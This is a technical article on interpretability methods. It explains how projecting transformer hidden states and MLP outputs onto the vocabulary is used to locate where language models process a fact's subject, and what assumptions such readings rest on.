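# Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary to locate where a language model processes a fact's subject

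## Background: hidden states, MLP layers and recalled facts

A language model predicts how a text continues by passing lists of numbers, called vectors, through a stack of similar layers. Normally, only the vectors from the top layer are multiplied by the matrix that turns them into scores over words. Vocabulary projection multiplies a vector from a lower layer by the same matrix to get a ranking of words from that layer too. Researchers use it to study how models recall facts. They project the vectors that a model computes at the name of a person, company or place, note in which layers words associated with that name rise in the ranking, and infer that the model processes the name in those layers. This inference is risky because the layer where a fact becomes readable may not be the layer that computed it.

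### One prompt, from tokens to a prediction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model with the relevant knowledge continues with "Apple". The paper studies two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are decoder-only transformers, like most current language models.

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). Names often take several tokens. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". If we treat each word of the Beats Music prompt as one token for simplicity, the prompt has five positions. For each token, the model looks up a vector in its embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters,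 this vector has 1,600 entries. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that most newer models encode position later, inside the attention computation.

From here on the model holds one vector per position, the hidden state, and every transformer layer adds two updates to it. For position *i* and layer *l*:

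$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

The term *a* comes from the attention layer, which mixes in information from the hidden states at position *i* and at earlier positions. A mask blocks all later positions. The term *m* comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and has no access to the others:

$$m_i^{l} = W_F^{l}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{l}(x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l})\big)$$

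The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times as many entries, the function σ transforms each entry nonlinearly, and the second matrix brings the result back to 1,600 entries. GPT-J differs in running its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so its MLP layer receives the hidden state without the attention update. Many newer models add a gating matrix. All of these models still add the MLP layer's output to the hidden state.

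Written out over all layers, the last hidden state is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}\big)$$

In the 48-layer GPT-2, the final hidden state is the sum of 97 vectors, one embedding and 96 updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and points out that whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A word that scores high in the hidden state after layer 30 may therefore owe its score to an update from layer 10. Projecting a single MLP output instead of the whole sum isolates what that layer's MLP added, though the MLP may only have put something already present into a more legible form.

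After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token:

$$z_i = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{L})\,W_U, \qquad p_i(v) = \frac{e^{z_i(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z_i(u)}}$$

Each entry of *z* is a logit, the dot product of the normalised hidden state with one token's column. The second formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, shifts and rescales the vector to mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The same kind of step precedes every attention and MLP layer. The equations above omit it, as most of the literature does. LayerNorm steps appear to be largely dispensable in GPT-2 after training. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove all of them from the largest version, increasing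 its loss by 0.03.

A token's rank is its position in the vocabulary sorted by score, with rank 1 for the highest score. Softmax preserves order, so logits and probabilities give the same ranks.

### A fact and its two positions

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In the example, the subject is Beats Music, the relation is "owned by", and the object, or answer, is Apple. An attribute is any word related to the subject, whether or not it answers the question in the prompt. Both "streaming" and "Apple" are attributes of Beats Music.

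"Music" is the last subject token and the first position where the whole name is available. Because of the mask, the hidden state at "Beats" cannot depend on the word after it, so nothing at that position distinguishes the company from a drum pattern. The hidden state at "Music" likewise cannot depend on the later words "is owned by", so it would be exactly the same if the prompt continued with "was founded in". This fits what Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment, the build-up of many different attributes at this position.

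The other position is "by", the final position, from which the model predicts the answer. Only attention layers move information between positions, so anything the model computed at "Music" has to reach "by" through them. A fact can therefore become readable at both positions, in different layers, and a claim that a model recalls a fact "in layer 20" is incomplete without the position. Meng and colleagues found, using an intervention rather than projection, that hidden states strongly affect the answer in the middle layers at the last subject token and in the last layers at the final position.

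### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the model's own output step and applies it early, to the hidden state after any layer *l*:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_i^{l}) = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{l})\,W_U$$

It needs no training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show how the formula follows from the sum above. The model's true logits are

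$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big(x_i^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\big(a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}\big)\Big)W_U$$

and the logit lens is what remains when one sets all the later updates to zero. A reading after layer 20 of 48 is thus the prediction of a model with its top 28 layers cut off. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary stand-in, as Belrose and colleagues remark: if the missing updates are far from zero on average, the output step receives a vector unlike those it was fitted to. Researchers also project attention and MLP outputs on their own, before the model adds them to the hidden state, although it is less obvious why an isolated update should be legible at all.

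The name "logit lens" comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about GPT-2. Its main plots are grids, with consecutive tokens from the GPT-3 paper's abstract along the bottom and every other layer, for legibility, running upwards. Each cell shows the top-scoring token at that position and layer. Other plots show the rank of the model's final top token in each layer, and the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between each layer's reading and the final output.

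The readings converged gradually on the final prediction and often came close to it well before the last layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and still later ones gave better guesses, although some of these phases could be missing. After "an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". The final prediction could still be wrong. After "model with 175", where the text had "billion", the lens gave "million" at first and a comma at the end.

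One example in the post bears directly on recall. The prompt's first sentence noted that people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter. The second began "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. At the position of that prediction, "plasma" ranked poorly until the very last layers, but at the position of the first "plasma", it ranked very well throughout the network. Someone who looked only at the second position would have concluded that the model had lost the word for most of its depth. The post cautions that the lens reveals "some of what is going on, not all of it", and that the vectors probably hold other information that scores over tokens cannot express.

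Some months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had done nearly the same thing in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* with BERT, a model that learns by restoring masked words. They fed every layer's hidden states to BERT's output layer and mostly got the input sentence back, with more than 80% of tokens correct in the intermediate layers of most of the models they tried. GPT-2's readings almost never looked like the input, probably because BERT's output layer learns to predict the token at its own position, while GPT-2's learns to predict the next one. This makes readings at the last subject token a little odd. At "Music", the output step scores candidates for the next word, such as "is". A high score for "Apple" there is a sign that the hidden state has something to do with Apple, rather than a prediction that "Apple" comes next.

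*LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) applies the same formula to the newer models Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, while Belrose and colleagues report that the lens works badly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. Even where it works, it yields correlations, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that the lens can mislead in two ways. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the prediction depends on may never appear as a top token.

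### Knockout and patching

To find out what a model uses, researchers change something inside it and measure the effect on its output. One such method, knockout, sets a component's output or an attention link's weight to zero. Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP updates at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers at a time. They cut an attention link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero.

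Patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The experimenter saves an MLP output from the Louvre run, inserts it into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift points to components that process the landmark, whereas a knockout also removes whatever the component contributed to grammar or to the choice of language. Inserting a vector from an intact run into a damaged one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse swap tests whether the intact vector was necessary.

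### Who needs to know the layers

The practical question is which layers turn a name into knowledge about its bearer. Some researchers ask it simply to explain recall. In the usual account, early attention layers gather the tokens of the name, early MLP layers supply the knowledge, and information from the relation then travels to the final position. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) summarises this account but disputes part of it, finding that retrieval is redundant and scattered over layers that do not form one block. Other evidence points to a narrow range of layers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) ranked all MLP neurons of a 28-layer model by how stably they responded to a given entity across prompts, and for 99% of entities the top neuron lay in layers 0 to 5. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since a neuron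 can identify an entity without storing what the model knows about it. The layers involved also vary with architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found recall concentrated in early MLP layers in GPT-type models but more in attention layers in Qwen-type ones.

Anyone who edits or removes a fact in a model must first choose which layer to change. Meng and colleagues chose one MLP layer in the middle of the network and rewrote it to associate the Space Needle with Paris. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced 100 entities through a model and used the results to justify making its changes in MLP layers. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) ran a similar trace on Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2 and found that the effect of MLP outputs at the last subject token peaked in the lowest layers. Edits there significantly damaged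 the models' general abilities, so the method targets the middle layers, where the effect at the final position peaks.

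## Why an MLP output can be read as scores over words, and what that assumes

The unembedding matrix is trained on the normalised hidden state after the last layer, so projecting the output of an MLP layer halfway up the network gives it a different kind of input. Two properties of transformers partly justify doing this. First, an MLP output is a weighted sum of vectors that are the same for every prompt, so one can project each vector to see which words get the highest scores. Second, layers only add to the hidden state, so every MLP output at a position is a term in the sum that the unembedding matrix multiplies there.

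### An MLP output as a weighted sum of stored vectors

An MLP layer contains two matrices. Call the rows of the first $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and the columns of the second $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and write $h$ for the vector that enters the layer. The output is then

$$m = \sum_j c_j\, v_j + b, \qquad c_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot h)$$

The layer takes the dot product of $h$ with each $k_j$, applies σ to get a coefficient $c_j$, and adds $c_j v_j$ to the output. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls the $k_j$ keys and the $v_j$ values ("feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer). The terms come from neural memories, an older design that compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted average of the values. Unlike the weights in that average, an MLP layer's coefficients need not sum to one. The largest GPT-2 has 6,400 key-value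 pairs in each layer and 307,200 in total.

Many papers omit the bias $b$, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes it. The bias is the same for every input, so it raises the scores of the same words each time and carries no information about a particular subject. Gated MLP layers, as in the Llama and Gemma models, compute each coefficient as a product of two terms, but their output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

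Now let $u_w$ be the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to word $w$. The projected score of $w$ is

$$u_w \cdot m = \sum_j c_j\,(u_w \cdot v_j) + u_w \cdot b$$

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, distinguish the two factors in each term. The product $u_w \cdot v_j$ is a static score that depends only on the model's weights, so each value vector gives a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary. The coefficient depends on the prompt and is the same for every word. It scales the value vector's scores and, if negative, reverses their ranking.

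### How the final logits split

Suppose for a moment that the model did no final normalisation. Adding $m$ to a hidden state $x$ would then add $u_w \cdot m$ to the logit of $w$, and because softmax exponentiates logits,

$$p(w) \propto e^{u_w \cdot x}\; e^{u_w \cdot m}$$

Each word's weight gets its own multiplier. A projected score of 0 leaves the weight unchanged, and a score of 3 multiplies it by about 20.

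Real models do normalise, and the normalisation of a sum is not the sum of the normalisations, because the model divides by a number that depends on the whole sum. RMS normalisation, a simpler relative of LayerNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square $s$ and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \frac{x}{s} \odot \gamma, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{h=1}^{d} x_h^2}$$

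The way round this is to run the model, note the value of $s$ for the final hidden state, and from then on treat it as a constant. Everything else is linear, so the logit at position *i* splits into one term per update:

$$z_i(w) = \frac{1}{s_i}\Big(x_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(a_i^l + m_i^l\big)\Big) \cdot (\gamma \odot u_w)$$

The MLP layer at depth *l* contributes $m_i^l \cdot (\gamma \odot u_w)/s_i$ to word *w*'s score. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which one can do term by term, and adds an offset, which adds a constant to each word's score. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) derives this as the "distributive law" of LayerNorm. Interpretability researchers widely use this split, which they call direct logit attribution. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points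 out that treating the standard deviation $s_i$ as a constant does not change the computed result.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the split between MLP and attention outputs to prompts that forbid a model from using a certain word. MLP outputs raised the forbidden word's logit in every late layer, whether or not the model then used the word, while attention outputs lowered it in the last layers. Projecting the hidden state alone would have shown only the net effect.

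### What normalisation does to the reading

A toy model with two-dimensional hidden states and a three-word vocabulary shows how much the normalisation affects the scores. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the". The hidden state is (1, 2), the MLP output is (3, 0), and all gains are 1.

| Vector projected | Normalisation | Paris | Rome | the | Probability of Paris |
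|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (1, 2) | none | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.09 |
| State plus MLP output (4, 2) | none | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.87 |
| State (1, 2) | RMS | 1.26 | 2.53 | 1.90 | 0.16 |
| State plus MLP output (4, 2) | RMS | 2.53 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| MLP output alone (3, 0) | RMS | 2.83 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| Smaller MLP output alone (0.03, 0) | RMS | 2.83 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

Without normalisation, adding the MLP output raises Paris from 0.09 to 0.87. If the model normalises the sum, as a real model would, Paris ends at 0.55. Applying the logit-lens formula to the MLP output alone gives 0.77, but this reading doesn't reflect the output's size, because normalising the output by itself discards it. In the last row, an output a hundred times smaller also gives 0.77, although adding it to the state would raise Paris only from 0.156 to 0.161.

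Ranks also don't show how large an update is. Dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a negligible update and a huge one in the same direction rank the vocabulary identically. If "Apple" has rank 1 in some layer's MLP output, the output points towards "Apple", but it may be too small to matter. To compare how much each layer contributes at a position, one has to divide every layer's output by the same $s$.

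LayerNorm complicates this further because its gains and offset do change the order of words. Normalising each update separately also adds the full offset every time, whereas the true sum contains it once. To check how much this matters for GPT-2's value vectors, Geva and colleagues compared each vector's top 30 tokens with and without LayerNorm in the 2022 paper. The overlap (tokens on both lists as a share of tokens on either) averaged 64.5%, against roughly zero for random vectors. They concluded that the same concepts appear with or without LayerNorm. That seems fair for recognising a topic, but less so for following the exact rank of one word.

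Holding $s$ fixed shows exactly where a logit came from, but it is a poor guide to what would happen without the update. In the toy model, the logit of Paris splits into 0.63 from the state and 1.90 from the MLP output. Without the MLP output, however, Paris would fall only from 2.53 to 1.26, because the remaining vector is shorter and the model divides it by a smaller number. The mismatch is worse for Rome, whose logit would double without the MLP output even though the split attributes none of it to that output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats this as a form of self-repair, in which normalisation amplifies the remaining components when one is removed.

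In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared the fixed-scale contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the head's true effect, which is the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final hidden state and normalised again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, the difference was zero, as the algebra implies. These figures are for attention heads, and the error for MLP outputs could be larger or smaller.

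The same paper shows that some MLP neurons act almost entirely through the normalisation. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", whose value vectors are long but affect all logits about equally. Replacing the activations of three of them with their averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. A list of the words these neurons favour would reveal little about what they do.

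The fixed-scale split can also attribute part of a logit to an update that has no effect on it. If the MLP output in the toy model were (1, 2), a copy of the state, the sum (2, 4) would normalise to the same vector as before and no logit would change, but the split would attribute half of every logit to the update. *READ* (2026) found this to be a serious problem in a video model, where 32–44% of the readout direction lay along the hidden state and so could not affect the logit. The paper's method instead uses the gradient of the logit, averaged along the path from the state before a block's update to the state after it. A single gradient taken at the final state would be too crude, because a typical block moved the state by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%.

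### Whether the stored vectors stand for recognisable concepts

This algebra would hold even if the value vectors were noise, so whether the words a value vector favours are related to one another is an empirical question. The two papers on key-value memories approached it differently.

In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues studied whether keys and values match, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They looked up the training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students read the top 25 passages for each of 160 keys and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as passages ending in the same word, and more often about meaning in the upper layers. For example, one key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

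They then took the passage that most activated each key and checked whether the top word of the matching value vector was the next word in that passage. In layers 1 to 10 the two words almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. Among the 100 value vectors whose top word had the highest probability, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 matched the next word in at least one of their key's top 50 passages. The strongest evidence for the key-value account therefore comes from the upper layers and concerns the next word.

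The 2022 paper no longer required a value vector to predict the next word and tested only whether its top words form a pattern. Graduate students looked at the 30 top tokens of ten random value vectors per layer, in the same Wikipedia model and in the 12-layer GPT-2, and marked every pattern that covered at least four tokens. They could assign 55.1% of the tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and about 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the shares were 22.7% and 16%. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. The students found such concepts in all layers, including those where the earlier test found no agreement. The paper suggests that these shares are underestimates, since the students saw the tokens without context and some patterns take specialised knowledge to notice.

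Value vectors also seem to work mainly by promoting words. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues compared words that an MLP update moved into first place for good with words that an update displaced from it. In each case, they looked at the ten sub-updates (coefficient times value vector) with the greatest weight. These gave the new top words a mean score of 1.3 and the displaced words 0.1. The displaced words had mostly been overtaken by words that were promoted more strongly. When the researchers raised the coefficients of ten value vectors whose top tokens included words like "safe", the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, so at least some of these vectors have the effect their top tokens suggest.

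These results concern single value vectors, but a researcher who wants to locate a fact usually projects the whole MLP output, and whole outputs were much harder to interpret. Leaving out function words and punctuation, the students could assign only 19.7% of the top tokens of an MLP output to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2. The paper says that the projection of the full output "is not interpretable". One reason is that many value vectors contribute at once. The 2020 paper found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's coefficients were active for a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the whole output differed from the top word of every value vector in the layer. Another reason is that a small group of value vectors, under 2% of the total, sometimes gives common or very rare words extreme scores that outweigh the rest.

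This poor result is less of a problem for studying facts. The annotators had to find a theme in a list of 30 tokens, but someone studying "Beats Music" knows in advance which words to look for. "Apple" may rise from rank 20,000 to rank 300 in an MLP output without making the top 30 any more coherent. Still, the result means that we can't tell what a layer is doing just by reading its MLP output.

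*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) suggests that even a single neuron's word list leaves out a great deal. Its method, ROTATE, builds on the observation that neurons known to encode one clear concept have projections with high kurtosis, meaning that a few words get extreme scores and the rest score near the average. ROTATE changes the direction of a neuron's weight vector to raise the kurtosis while staying close to the original. It then masks the words it has found and repeats the process, for 50 rounds in all. The resulting directions, called vocabulary channels, split a neuron into several concepts. One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has channels for "negative" and "positive", for "wasn't" and "didn't", and for "until". The sign of the neuron's activation determines which of them it promotes, so its value vector alone does not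 determine what it does for a given prompt.

To test the channels of value vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted a neuron's vector into the model in place of a token and let the model generate text from it. Removing a channel from the vector cut the frequency of that channel's words by 87–90%, whereas removing a different channel increased it by 14–24%. For 20 neurons in Gemma, they also checked how the channels' top words ranked in the ordinary projection. About 97% were outside the top 200, and the median rank was about 122,000 in a vocabulary of 256,000, roughly what a random word would get. This check used the weights that determine when a neuron fires, and the result may differ for the value vectors it writes. If the result does carry over, a low rank in a projection is weak evidence that a concept is missing from the vector.

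### What the reading assumes

To get from these projections to a claim about where a model processes something, one needs four assumptions.

Reading an MLP output as scores over words assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The sum guarantees only that the part of an early update that lies along the column for "Apple" stays there until a later layer cancels it. Early layers may encode information in different directions, which later layers convert. The 2020 paper calls the assumption naive and suggests that its failure may explain the near-zero agreement in the lower layers. With this in mind, Avrahamy and colleagues studied layers 4 and 18 in Gemma-2, which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but only layers 18 and 22 in Llama-3.1. Trained lenses such as the tuned lens relax the assumption by learning a translation for each layer.

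Reading an MLP output as scores over words assumes that the normalisation factor stays fixed. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) attach a similar condition to their use of logits in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, where a component's logits measure its additive contribution only if no normalisation intervenes. The factor also varies across positions and prompts. Contributions to different logits at one position share a scale, but a contribution of 2 at "Music" may not be the same amount as a contribution of 2 at "by".

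The reading counts only the direct path, on which an update travels unchanged to the output. Every later layer at that position also receives the update as part of its input and may change its own output as a result. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists the effects this omits for attention heads, and the same argument applies to MLP outputs. A later attention head can amplify an update's contribution or cancel it, and cancellation can reverse the sign of the true effect. A later MLP layer can convert an update that favours no relevant word into one that does, and because MLP layers are nonlinear, no linear reading of the earlier state can reveal this. The error tends to be largest for early layers, because more layers follow them. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw signs of such conversion in multiple-choice questions, where the layer identified as decisive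 by patching came slightly before the layers that raised the answer's score most.

Finally, the concept must correspond to a single token. The unembedding matrix has a column for "Apple", but none for the whole name "Pietro Mennea" or for an idea like "villages in Europe near rivers", an example from the 2022 paper. Researchers can look for the first token of a longer name, but "New" could begin "New York" or "New Zealand". The 2022 paper acknowledges that its method may depend on how a model splits words into tokens. Its Wikipedia model had a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, whereas GPT-2 has far fewer tokens, many of them word fragments. This may partly explain why annotators recognised fewer concepts in GPT-2, though the models also differ in other ways.

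### The gap at the last subject token

Even if all four assumptions held, the derivation would not justify looking for a fact's answer at its subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the MLP output at "Music" contributes directly to predicting the next word, "is", but the model predicts "Apple" at "by". The sum of updates at "by" does not include the MLP output at "Music", so that output's projected score for "Apple" is not part of the logit that determines the answer.

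The attention head that carries information from "Music" to "by" multiplies the hidden state at "Music" by two matrices, one after the other, before it adds the result at "by". Zhang and colleagues merge the two into a single matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head transmits. If the head gives "Music" the attention weight α, its contribution to the answer's logit at "by" is

$$\frac{\alpha}{s_{\text{by}}}\;\mathrm{Norm}(x_{\text{Music}})\,W_{OV}\,(\gamma \odot u_{\text{Apple}})$$

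The direction that matters at "Music" is therefore $W_{OV}(\gamma \odot u_{\text{Apple}})$. Vocabulary projection uses $\gamma \odot u_{\text{Apple}}$ instead, and the architecture doesn't require the two directions to be the same.

In the toy model, suppose an MLP layer writes (0, 3) at the last subject token, and a head swaps the two coordinates as it copies the vector to the final position. Ignoring normalisation, a projection at the subject gives Rome a score of 6 and Paris 0. The vector that arrives at the final position is (3, 0), which gives Paris 6 and Rome 0. The model answers "Paris", although someone who looked only at the projection at the subject would have expected "Rome". A word can also score high at the subject without any head copying that information to the final position.

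Training pushes a model to prepare useful information at the subject, because later predictions depend on it, but that information need not take the form of scores for the right words. The 2020 results give some reason to expect that it will not, since they tie the value vectors of the upper layers to the word that comes immediately next. The 2022 results are more encouraging because they show that value vectors at all depths can promote groups of related words, but they do not cover what happens at the name of a subject. In some models, a projection at the last subject token shows the answer, but this is an empirical finding and does not follow from the derivation. Where the projection fails to show the answer, the model may still hold it in a form that only its attention heads can use.

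## Setting up the measurement: facts, positions, tokens, scores and cut-offs

To measure whether a fact's answer is readable at its subject in a given model, a researcher chooses the facts, the position, the vector to project, the tokens to look up, the score, the rule that turns scores into a layer range, and the controls. Each choice can change which layers the study reports, so it is safest to make them all before looking at any results.

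### Facts the model recalls

Researchers usually keep only the facts that the model predicts correctly. Geva and colleagues, for example, used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 completes correctly, taken from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. But a correct answer does not prove that the model recalled the fact. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish.

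In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) checked GPT-2's 1,209 correct CounterFact completions and found 510 that may rest on a shallow cue. The possible cue was the wording of the prompt in 335 cases, where the same answer ranked among the model's top ten when a word like "He" or "It" replaced the subject. It was the person's name in 155 cases and both in 20. About 365 of the 1,209 completions, including some of the 510, were about subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model had probably not memorised the facts.

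Their own selection procedure, PRISM, is stricter. It puts each subject into several paraphrases of the question and treats an answer as confident only if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. To count as exact recall, a confident answer must also be correct, its subject must be popular on Wikipedia, and three filters must find no sign of a shortcut. The filters check whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, whether the model associates the answer with the name alone, and whether the model gives the same answer regardless of the subject. Only 191 facts passed for GPT-2, and 580 for Llama 2 7B. PRISM also collects guesses, which are answers of the right type that appear for only one paraphrase, and confident answers about invented people such as "Serok Nuvrome", about whom the model can't have memorised anything.

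This sorting changes where a model appears to process a subject. Saynova and colleagues corrupted the subject in GPT-2's input, then restored internal vectors to see which ones brought the answer back. Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For guesses, late layers at the final position mattered most, and for the invented people no position stood out. When the researchers pooled the three groups in roughly equal shares, the peak at the last subject token reappeared, even though two of the three groups did not show it on their own. These results come from interventions, but a projection curve averaged over a mixed sample could mislead in the same way.

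PRISM's filters miss some cases. For example, GPT-2 confidently linked the invented name "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec, presumably because of the surname. Saynova and colleagues also got different results for high-probability and low-probability predictions within the same group. It therefore seems wise to record the probability of each answer and check whether the layers identified depend on it.

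### The last subject token and the assembly of names

Researchers usually read the hidden state at the subject's last token because that is the first position with access to the whole name. Two studies of 32-layer Llama models suggest that the models assemble multi-token words and names at their last token, over several layers.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closest to the vector for the whole word. From layer 8 onward, it often was. The share of words for which this was true peaked at more than 80% in layer 15, then declined, possibly because the hidden state was turning into a prediction of the next word.

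Words that always take several tokens have no vector of their own, so the researchers inserted the hidden state at the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the original word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with hidden states from every layer.

The last piece attended strongly to the earlier pieces in the first two or three layers and much less after that. MLP layers then seem to supply the meaning of the whole word. In one experiment, the researchers split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital, which it got right 88% of the time. Removing the MLP outputs that projected to the country's name, in about 5% of the layers, lowered accuracy to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of random MLP outputs.

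Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a complementary effect for the names in CounterFact. They trained linear classifiers to recover the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. In the early layers, the classifiers' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply at the last subject token but not at other positions. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the model seems to replace information about the separate words with a representation of the films.

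A reading in layer 2 therefore probably reflects "nea", the last token of "Pietro Mennea", more than the sprinter himself. If the answer first becomes readable in layer 6, this may partly reflect how many layers the model needed to combine the name's tokens. That number may differ between one-token and four-token names, so it makes sense to group facts by the length of the subject's name, or at least to report the lengths.

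A model sometimes recognises a subject before reaching its last token. Feucht and colleagues point out that after reading "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have recognised the Eiffel Tower. For predictable names like this, the earlier subject positions are worth reading too.

The hidden state at the last subject token does not depend on later words, so a paraphrase can change that state only by changing the text before the subject, as in "The owner of Beats Music is".

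### MLP output or hidden state

The projected hidden state shows the layer by which a word has become readable, and the projected MLP outputs show which MLP layers promote that word. The word can appear in the MLP outputs at an earlier layer than in the hidden state.

Kaplan and colleagues saw this lag when they introduced typos into words and looked for the intended word at the last token. The word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden states. In any one layer, fewer words were readable from the MLP output than from the hidden state, but 70% of the words appeared in the MLP output of at least one layer, a larger share than appeared in the hidden states. A study that projects MLP outputs may therefore report an earlier range of layers than one that projects hidden states, even if their findings about the model are consistent.

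Attention outputs should also be projected separately. *TriLens* (2026) explains that an attention output and an MLP output can pull in opposite directions, and that this conflict is then not visible in the hidden state. Ranks don't show how large an update is, so it is useful to report its size too, as *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for the MLP and attention updates in each layer.

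Studies can also use different matrices for the projection. Kaplan and colleagues used the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix because they wanted to identify the current word, not the next one. The two matrices can rank tokens differently in models that keep them separate, so a study should state which matrix it used.

### Which tokens to look up

The simplest target is the first token of the answer. Geva and colleagues use the token that the model predicts, which may be a fragment such as "Wash" for "Washington". A high score is less informative when the fragment is shorter. Saynova and colleagues therefore accept a Llama 2 prediction as correct only if it has more than three characters and matches the start of the answer. "Constantin" passes for "Constantinople", and if the space before the word counts as a character, "Bed" also passes for "Bedford".

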